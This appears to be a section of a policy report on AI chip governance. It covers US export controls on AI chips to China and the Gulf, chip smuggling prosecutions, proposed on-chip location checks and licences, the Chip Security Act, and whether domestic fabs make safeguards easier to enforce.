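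Sastry and colleagues propose that regulators leave consumer devices and small clusters alone, collect as little data as possible, and use chip controls only for harms too large to compensate afterwards. Their other proposed protections are a review of the thresholds at least once a year and a right for companies to challenge decisions in court. Only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip, so a narrow system could leave almost everyone unaffected.

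Keeping the system narrow gets harder as AI training becomes more efficient. If a government lowers its threshold threefold each year to keep up, a rule that begins with clusters of 32,000 chips covers clusters of 44 chips after six years. Many universities and ordinary companies have that many. Barnett would slow this erosion by restricting research that makes training more efficient, and suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would be much more intrusive than counting chips. A government unwilling to do this would have to accept that its threshold stops fewer dangerous models each year.

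## What conditions have governments attached to exports of AI chips?

The United States has by far the most elaborate conditions on AI chip exports, and its law covers chips made almost anywhere. Most of these conditions protect the American lead in AI, the supply of chips to American buyers, or military security. The current rule for sales to China requires independent testing of the chips, but not of the AI models that run on them.

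### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A GPU can travel from a fab in Taiwan to a server plant in Malaysia and a data centre in Thailand without ever entering the United States. American export law still covers it, because of the foreign direct product rule. The version for AI chips applies when two things are true:

1. The chip, or the server containing it, exceeds a set level of performance.
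2. The chip is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or comes from a plant whose major equipment is.

Nearly every leading-edge AI chip meets the second condition, because chip designers and fabs depend on American software and machines. US law then treats the chip much like one exported from the United States. Separate country lists determine where it can go without a licence. The rule once covered only chips bound for certain countries, but it now applies worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest changes, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

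TSMC obeys US export rules because losing American machines, spare parts and software would cripple its fabs. When the US applied such a rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. But a foundry can only comply if it knows who its customer is, and TSMC later made dies for another Chinese designer that ended up in Huawei's AI chips. Since January 2025, US rules have presumed that advanced chips from unapproved designers are restricted unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

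### From the 2022 controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, first restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. One limit was on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China modified versions with slower connections. BIS blocked those a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of an H100's processing performance. The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

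President Biden's last big chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have set conditions worldwide. Eighteen allies and partners could have imported chips freely, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. China and other countries under a US arms embargo would have received almost none. Most other countries would each have had a quota of about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. TPP is the performance measure used for the January tariff. Small orders would not have counted towards the quota, and data-centre operators that met security standards could have received separate allowances.

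The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also introduced a control on the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The framework was probably the closest the United States has come to a worldwide system that tied access to chips to the protection of AI models.

Industry and several allies objected to the quotas. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the export classification for model weights.

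### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence to send an H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, under these conditions:

- **Performance.** The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, and must already be on sale in the United States. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Blackwell and Rubin do not.
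- **American orders.** The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order from a US customer, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.
- **Volume.** China's total for each product, measured in TPP, can be at most 50% of what US customers have received since the product's launch.
- **Users.** The chips cannot be for military users or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The buyer must check its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places.
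- **Models.** If the buyer rents out the chips, it cannot pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission. It also cannot give barred users access to the trained algorithms.
- **Security and testing.** The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

The condition on foundry capacity is hard to meet during the 2026 shortage. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related processes, and its 5/4 nm lines were full in the second quarter. A new wafer of H200s would therefore almost always use capacity that could have gone to an American order. Chips from existing stock would avoid the problem, but a new production run could meet the condition only if no US customer wanted the capacity.

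The volume cap still allows large sales to China. If American customers had received two million H200s, China could buy one million. The cap counts every chip shipped since launch, so it does not shrink when American companies retire old ones.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the rule would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips it was expected to make that year. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s, which would make the two amounts roughly equal. By either estimate, the rule could have greatly increased China's supply.

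Tang and Tran also doubt that the United States can enforce the limits on users. A buyer can move chips after import or hide behind a shell company, and the Chinese state encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces. American officials cannot inspect data centres in China at will, so their best evidence is likely to be the buyer's own paperwork, supplied through an exporter that wants the sale to go ahead.

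### First claim for American buyers

The proposed GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to US buyers before selling them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia opposed the measure, saying the company was not depriving American customers of chips, and Congress left it out of the final law that December.

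The January rule gave American buyers a similar advantage, but it is less secure than a law because BIS can change it without a vote. Supporters of a law could try again through the defence bill that Senate leaders were adding to a year-end package in early December 2026.

How much American buyers would gain depends on the size of the sales. BIS approved 879,000 AI chips for China in six months. Making that many H200s would take about 22,000 wafers at the mature yield assumed earlier, or roughly a month's output from a full fab of the size assumed for Arizona. The same wafers could supply the dies for about 440,000 Blackwell GPUs. Such a law would therefore have helped US customers noticeably without ending the shortage, and it would have favoured them regardless of how safely they use AI.

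### Why the chips pass through the United States

BIS can already regulate H200 chips in Taiwan under US law, even if they never enter the United States. But the January rule relaxed the licensing policy only for exports from the United States, so a direct shipment from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. The chips must also pass a laboratory test in the United States, and importing them for the test triggers the 25% tariff because the exemptions cover only chips that stay in the country.

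White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* connects this arrangement to Trump's earlier statement that the government would receive 25% of the sales. The administration probably chose to collect the money when the chips enter the United States because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It had already tried a more direct approach in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China.

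The requirement to test chips in America makes much more sense as a way to collect the tariff than as a security measure. Testing can catch an exporter sending a faster chip than its licence allows, but a trusted laboratory in Taiwan could run the same tests.

The tariff does not cover every chip that qualifies for export. An H100 meets the performance limits in the January rule, but its memory is too slow to fall in either tariff band. Nvidia could in principle bring H100s into the United States for testing and then send them to China without owing the 25% tariff.

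### What reached China

BIS approved far more AI chips for sale to China than China received. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

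The committee objected that the US Department of War lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. That list is separate from the export rules' definition of a military user, so BIS could approve the sales without breaking its own rule. The approvals suggest the ban on military users was narrower in practice than many in Congress expected. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

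Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026).

Beijing imposed its own conditions, requiring import licences and reportedly telling some companies to buy a certain amount of domestic hardware alongside foreign chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US-licensed allowance also had to stay outside the mainland. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the US rule, which still presumes that licences for Chinese companies' sites abroad will be denied.

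Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third quarter, which ended on 25 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, Nvidia would have sold about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number BIS had approved. If customs officers valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff would have brought in about $600 million.

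On 17 November, Nvidia, the largest supplier, said it was no longer shipping Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. Beijing had already been refusing most deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The January rule, which Nvidia has stopped using for now, still seems to be in force, since Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes BIS made in November does not include its repeal.

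### The November rule on remote access

A Chinese company does not need to import chips if it can rent them abroad. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Some of that training may have taken place in data centres outside China. This is weak evidence about any particular model, but renting chips was clearly an attractive alternative to importing them.

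Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. That equals about 760 H200s, or fewer than 120 Rubins. On the assumptions used earlier for training runs, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, the level at which California's safety law applies.

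The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting work between sites. Sites that already serve Chinese customers above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future chips. BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on. Qualifying American companies are exempt from the requirements for those five countries if exporters report the transactions.

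The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. Even the low figure is more than four times what Nvidia would earn from a year of H200 sales at the third-quarter rate. If Jefferies is roughly right, China-linked demand in other countries mattered much more than the direct sales that Congress and the White House had argued about.

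A chip that stays in a data centre inside the United States is not an export. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over foreign customers who use such chips through the cloud. Tang and Tran's working group thought limits on data centres abroad were easier to impose, since the government can attach them to the chips' export licences.

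The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions. It also says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as protecting "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

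### How many of the conditions are AI safeguards?

The table sorts the January rule's conditions by their main purpose. Some serve more than one.

| Purpose | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| National advantage | Performance limits; 50% volume cap |
| US supply | No delay to American orders; no diversion of foundry capacity |
| Revenue | Testing on American soil, which triggers the tariff |
| Security | Bans on military and weapons use; customer checks; list of remote users; limits on sharing weights and algorithms; physical security |
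| Safe use of AI | None as a main purpose |

A few of the security conditions could still reduce the risks from AI. Customer checks might stop a weapons programme from renting the chips, and the limits on sharing weights might keep a dangerous model away from some users. These conditions count as safeguards under a broad definition, but they restrict who gets the technology and don't make the model itself safer.

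Suppose Tencent trains a chatbot on licensed H200s, and the chatbot will explain how to make a dangerous virus. Tencent did not buy the chips for biological weapons, so it has probably not broken the weapons condition. The rule does not require Tencent to test the model, fix the problem or report it. The limits on sharing model weights apply only to buyers that rent out the chips, and even they can share weights with users they have disclosed.

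The rule already requires an independent laboratory, a certificate and a list of users, and BIS could also have made licences conditional on a safety test for any large model trained on the chips. Enforcing this inside China would be at least as hard as enforcing the ban on military use, and Beijing might refuse chips that came with American inspectors. An exporter would also struggle to certify what its customer's future models could do. Such a condition would therefore probably achieve little in China, but these problems apply much less in countries that want a close relationship with the United States.

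### The Gulf deals

Stronger conditions are most likely to be found on exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, because both want large numbers of Blackwell chips and need US licences to get them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish in detail.

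| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main local buyer | G42 | Humain, owned by the state's investment fund |
| American involvement | US companies to run much of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | Partnerships with companies such as xAI |
| Promises on diversion | Government to align its security rules with US ones and prevent diversion | Government to protect American technology from foreign influence |
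| Chinese equipment | G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment | Humain said it would not buy from Huawei |
| Investment in return | UAE to fund US data centres at least as large as its own | Wider Saudi investment pledges |

The UAE's security terms look somewhat stronger than Saudi Arabia's, mainly because American cloud companies will operate much of the computing. Microsoft, for example, can see which customers are using its servers and cut them off, and it must answer to American courts if it breaks a licence. Humain, the Saudi company, plans to run more of its own capacity, so Washington has to rely more on what the company reports.

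Neither deal is known to require tests of the models trained on the chips. The closest earlier agreement dates from 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and the two companies gave the US and UAE governments binding assurances about security and the responsible development of AI. The assurances show that a chip buyer will accept conditions on AI use as part of a larger deal. It is hard to judge from outside whether they made any model safer.

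The Gulf states also agreed to these terms while they had few good alternatives. Huawei cannot yet make enough AI chips for China, let alone for export. If that changes, buyers will be harder to persuade to accept American conditions, and the conditions that cost them money or limit their independence will probably be dropped first.

### Smuggling and prosecutions

These conditions matter less if buyers can get chips without a licence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves little evidence. If the median is right, smugglers delivered more chips in 2024 than Nvidia probably sold to China under licence in its third quarter of 2026.

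Smugglers usually buy through a company in a country with looser rules, then send the chips on with false labels or paperwork. In a Texas case announced in December 2025, prosecutors described a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to an American server maker with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. The three allegedly used dummy servers to fool inspectors checking that the real ones were still there.

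Some licence applications may carry the same risk. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help it sell to Chinese companies. The committee's wording leaves open whether any of these possible fronts had smuggled chips.

Other governments have started to help enforce US export controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and Malaysia began requiring permits in July 2025 for exports of American AI chips. Breaking US export-control law carries a maximum prison sentence of 20 years, which should deter people who expect to be caught. But smuggling is very profitable, and as of 2025 BIS had only one export-control officer posted abroad to cover South-East Asia.

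## Can safeguards be built into chips when they are made?

A chip that could prove its location would make smuggling much easier to detect. Nvidia's H100 already contains most of the hardware needed for this, so adding location checks would mainly require software. Chips that reliably report what they are computing, or that stop working without a current licence, would need new hardware and several years of development.

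### What has to be in the hardware

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip. The manufacturer can update it after a sale, but a dishonest owner can also try to replace it. A safeguard in firmware is therefore only as secure as the hardware that checks the firmware.

| Feature | Where it has to go |
| --- | --- |
| Secret key, different for every chip | Fused into the chip during manufacture |
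| Secure start-up | Permanent code in the circuit design |
| Tamper resistance | Design of the chip and its package |
| Location replies | Firmware, if the chip has a key and secure start-up |
| Usage reports | Firmware for a basic version, new circuits for a secure one |

With secure start-up, the first code to run is part of the circuit, so nobody can change it. This code loads firmware only if it has the manufacturer's valid digital signature. The chip's secret key lets it sign its own messages, so a remote computer can verify which chip sent them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of what engineers could build, the H100 has both features.

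Extra security circuits need not take up much space. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small blocks across a GPU, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

Mistakes are a bigger problem because a manufacturer can't patch a flaw in the silicon. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, a protected area in Intel's processors, and a government with a laboratory could attack a GPU for months. Ansari therefore thinks designers should aim for chips that show signs of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals, rather than chips that nobody can break into.

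### Checking where a chip is

The simplest location check has three steps:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The random number stops a smuggler from replaying an old answer. The delay then limits the distance, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond:

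maximum distance = 300 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres, but 1,500 kilometres is the safe limit to assume.

Suppose an exporter sells GPUs to a data centre in Malaysia, and the server that checks their location is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from the server, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Any chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is therefore not in Shenzhen. A server in Seoul would be less useful because Beijing is within 1,500 kilometres of it, so a chip there could also answer within 10 milliseconds. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for a worldwide system, at a cost of less than $1 million over several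 years.

The check proves that something holding the chip's key was near the server at that moment. A slow reply proves very little, because network traffic may have delayed it. Relaying messages through Singapore wouldn't help a smuggler in Shenzhen, since the signal would still have to travel the full distance. But a smuggler who stole the key could use a cheap computer in Singapore to reply in place of the missing GPU.

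A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip or what for. If a Chinese company rented GPUs in Malaysia, the GPUs would still pass the check.

Smuggled chips would most likely stop responding, but broken chips and those in data centres without an internet connection don't respond either. If 1% of 5 million exported GPUs were offline for innocent reasons (both figures are illustrative), officials would have 50,000 unresponsive chips to account for. Smuggled chips would probably go offline in batches, which should make them easier to identify, but someone would still have to visit the site.

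### What is ready and what is still research

Ansari rates 20 possible measures by how close they are to use. The table gives the main ones.

| Readiness | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, data-centre inspections |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Location checks by software, a chip registry, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Secure counting of a chip's operations, proof of how a model was trained, off-switches |
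| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several governments approve, built-in limits on linking chips |

Nothing in the first row requires a change to the chip. The ratings come from published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so the ratings could leave out progress inside companies such as Nvidia.

The H100 already counts its operations, memory use and power draw, and these counts could be used to report workloads. But engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and firmware can access them, so an owner might falsify the totals. A more secure design would put a second processor in a sealed enclosure to check everything that enters or leaves the GPU. Nobody has published a working prototype of this design or shown how much it would slow the GPU down.

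Another approach is to detect training from the outside. Software that analysed power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. However, the test took place in a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested the method against a developer trying to disguise a training run.

A renewable licence would go further. A regulator would sign it for a set number of operations, and the chip would count them down. At the training speed assumed earlier, a licence for 10^21 operations would last an H100 about 29 days. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or, in one design, fall to 1% of its normal performance. A smuggled chip could be useless within a month, and a regulator could refuse to renew the licences of a developer that skipped its safety tests.

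Intel already sells something similar, charging customers to unlock features on processors they own. But a government cut off from AI chips would have a much stronger reason than Intel's customers to attack the lock with laboratory equipment. Ansari reports an estimate that secure versions of on-chip safeguards would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread.

Rival governments would also have to trust each other's chips. Barnett points out that mere suspicion of the monitoring could undermine an agreement between them. In that case, they could let each other see every workload, or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Switching the chips off would be much easier to check, but nobody could use them.

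### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the main American attempt to require location checks. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026.

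The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the annual defence bill in June is more flexible. It gives the department a year to write a final rule, which could accept any of these:

- regular audits of the chips at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American or other approved company that it can account for every chip
- location checks by software or firmware, using a trusted server
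- another method that the department finds reliable

The department could set different requirements for different countries and buyers, and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The rule might also require companies to report chips whose location they can't confirm.

The June text leaves out most safeguards that depend on how a chip is made. It does not direct the department to require off-switches or physical changes to chips. It also does not direct the department to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, or to foundries that only make other companies' designs. The department could demand stronger methods later, but it would have up to two years to study them and then up to two more to require them. If the act became law in December 2026, those methods might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

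Like the January rule on sales to China, the act controls where chips go and does not require anyone to test the models trained on them.

By 9 December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Negotiators may have changed details of the act's June text.

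The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten more government employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That is cheap, but ten people could not investigate many chips that fail to report their location, so exporters would have to do most of the investigating.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia seems to have been more confident about location checks in private than in public. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former chip designer, says Nvidia's staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says Nvidia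 put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The software is optional, so a smuggler can choose not to install it. It would help enforcement much more if Nvidia made it a condition of sale.

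Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China and that the company was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had previously said there was no evidence of such diversion.

### Back doors and lost sales

A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to reach or control a chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a back door. Nvidia said the chip had none. A year later the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, accusing the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global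 supply chains*).

Some American analysts share part of the concern. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that poorly designed rules could erode the trust that American chip sales depend on. It also objects that an earlier draft of the act did not explain what would happen if someone broke into a chip's protected hardware or faked its signals.

Supporters reply that the act requires no particular technology and that audits would work for sites without an internet connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that there are already working prototypes running on H100s and chips that send out data on their temperature and power use. Trade associations want proof that the technology works on a global scale before the government requires it. The fund calls this a "Catch-22" because only wide deployment could provide that proof. Two people told Reuters in 2025 that Google already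 tracks the location of its own AI chips.

Supporters have the better case on location checks. A chip that signs a random number reveals little except its approximate location, and the server cannot disable the chip. A faulty firmware update could still create a security hole, but so could any other update.

The fear of back doors is much more reasonable for renewable licences. Whoever controlled or stole the licensing key could shut down a foreign hospital's computers or a rival's data centres. Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, so this argument will probably matter more.

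Lost sales are unlikely to be a big problem soon, because China was already refusing most H200s and Huawei has too few AI chips to export. In case that changes, the June text lets the department waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

### How long new features take to spread

A new hardware feature reaches only new chips. If total computing capacity doubles every year, every new chip has the feature and no old chips retire, then after t years

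share of capacity with the feature = 1 − 1 ÷ 2^t

| Years after the first chips | Share if capacity doubles yearly | Share if it triples yearly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 89% |
| 3 | 88% | 96% |
| 4 | 94% | 99% |

If capacity doubles every year, the feature would reach half of all capacity one year after development ends and 90% after about three years and four months. If work on a secure licensing system started in January 2027 and took 18 months to four years, the system would reach half of capacity sometime between mid-2029 and early 2032, and 90% between late 2031 and spring 2034.

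These shares can be misleading because the old chips still exist. If the world's stock of chips tripled in 2026, as it did in 2025, it would equal about 60 million H100s at the end of the year. If it then doubled each year, it would reach 170 million by mid-2028, when the first licensed chips might appear. If just 1% of those older chips ended up with owners who wanted to avoid controls, they could support about 50 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

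Location checks could spread much faster, because a firmware update could add them to H100s and later GPUs that companies already own. The June text would not require the checks for most chips already abroad, since its main rule applies when someone exports or transfers a chip. Nvidia could offer the update anyway, and honest owners might install it to keep their warranty or technical support. Chips already smuggled into China would almost certainly never get it.

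## Does making chips at home make safeguards easier to enforce?

For the United States, making AI chips at home probably makes safeguards slightly easier to enforce in normal times, and would matter much more if Taiwan were cut off. The normal gain is small because American law already applies to both Nvidia and TSMC. Building fabs in many countries could make a future agreement with China harder to verify, though TSMC's plants in Arizona add far less to that difficulty than a separate Chinese supply chain does.

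### What a government can do with a fab on its own soil

A government can send inspectors into a domestic fab without another government's permission. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check whether a fab makes only authorised designs, stays below a production limit and builds required security features into its chips. A government could also make the fab keep records for a registry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry that covers chipmakers' production volumes, technical specifications and sales.

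Inspectors would be useful because someone could hide a lot of chips by falsifying a fab's records. Suppose Nvidia gets 6,000 wafers a month from TSMC's first Arizona fab, with 60 dies on each. Understating the yield by one percentage point would record 3,600 good dies a month as rejects. That is enough for 21,600 Blackwell GPUs a year, with the processing performance of about 50,000 H100s, more than the 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example needed. Anyone who stole the dies would still need memory and a packaging line, so inspectors should watch those steps too.

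This kind of monitoring has precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh or X-ray vehicles leaving them. Chip inspectors would have to work inside the fab, because a wafer of GPU dies is small enough to carry out in a bag and vehicle checks could miss it.

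Making chips at home can also give a government more reason to trust them. Ansari considers attacks on individual chips a less serious threat from states than a back door added during design, manufacture or packaging, which could affect an entire production run. A domestic fab gives foreign governments one less opportunity to add a back door. But dies made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging. Chinese buyers would also probably trust American-made chips less.

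Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 also gives the US government power over domestic factories, by letting the president make companies accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would seriously disrupt the civilian market. AI chips could plausibly have met both tests during the 2026 shortage.

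A priority order determines who gets chips first. The government could use one to equip a laboratory that tests AI models, but the order would not require a developer to submit a model for testing. Title I also covers the allocation of scarce materials, and a president might try to use that power to withhold chips from a developer that ignored safety rules. This would be an unusual use of a defence law, and the developer would probably sue.

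The act is also a weak basis for permanent rules. Most of its powers lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived them that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). They were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The administration was still directing money under the act to energy projects in October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). That money falls under a different title, so it doesn't prove that the priority powers survived. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April would extend the act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

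American fabs could also keep working if Taiwan were cut off. Threatening to withhold a developer's next chips has little effect when nobody has new chips to sell. But if American fabs were the main source of new chips outside China, the US government would have strong leverage over every developer that wanted more. This will only be possible once the United States can package GPUs and obtain memory without Taiwan, which is unlikely before 2028.

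### What US law already covers

Congress could require Nvidia to register every GPU it sells even if none of the chips were made in the United States, because Nvidia is based in California and knows which chips it ordered and who bought them. American export rules also apply to TSMC in Taiwan.

| Task | With the fab in Taiwan | What a fab in Arizona adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record every GPU | Require Nvidia to report its sales | An independent count of the dies |
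| Stop work for a banned customer | Threaten TSMC's access to American technology | A direct order that US courts can enforce |
| Inspect the fab | Ask TSMC and Taiwan's government | Inspectors with a legal right to enter |
| Put a government order first | Make Nvidia hand over chips it already has | Make the fab start new wafers |
| Supply chips during a blockade | Not possible | Possible once packaging and memory are available |

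The Defense Production Act has supported an AI safeguard that didn't depend on American fabs. President Biden's 2023 order used the act to require developers to report very large training runs. The requirement applied to the developers, which were American companies, even though their chips came mostly from Taiwan.

Inspectors in Phoenix would also see only part of the supply. On the assumptions above, the first fab could provide dies for only about a quarter of the GPUs that Nvidia was expected to make in 2026. The inspectors would lose sight of those dies when TSMC sent them to Taiwan. A packaging plant is a better place to count GPUs, because all of a GPU's dies and memory come together there.

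A dishonest customer could also avoid the fab with the strictest checks. If inspectors in Arizona had been looking for orders like the one that supplied Huawei with TSMC dies, the Chinese designer behind it could have used a fab in Taiwan. American inspections would therefore work best if TSMC applied the same checks everywhere, which the US government can already demand through export rules.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that monitoring data centres may be enough to enforce rules within one country. Tracking chips from the fab matters more when rival governments suspect each other of having secret data centres. An American fab gives the US government no new information about the data centres it would worry about most, which are in China.

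The hardest chips to find are those that have already left the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: controlling the chips in monitored data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two to remain possible even if dangerous training needs far fewer chips. Finding hidden chips would fail first, because satellites reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s.

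Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners, which gives an idea of how many chips could be hidden. More fabs in Arizona would not help locate these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, so political obstacles could still prevent the two jobs they consider manageable.

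### The case for keeping production concentrated

Barnett calls the concentration of chip production a "governance asset" that governments should preserve. Because there are so few fabs and suppliers, governments could track new production under a future agreement by monitoring only a few places. If production spread, tracking would become much harder, and the change would be hard to reverse. Barnett therefore recommends keeping export controls on chipmaking machines and, at a minimum, sending them only to places likely to accept inspections later.

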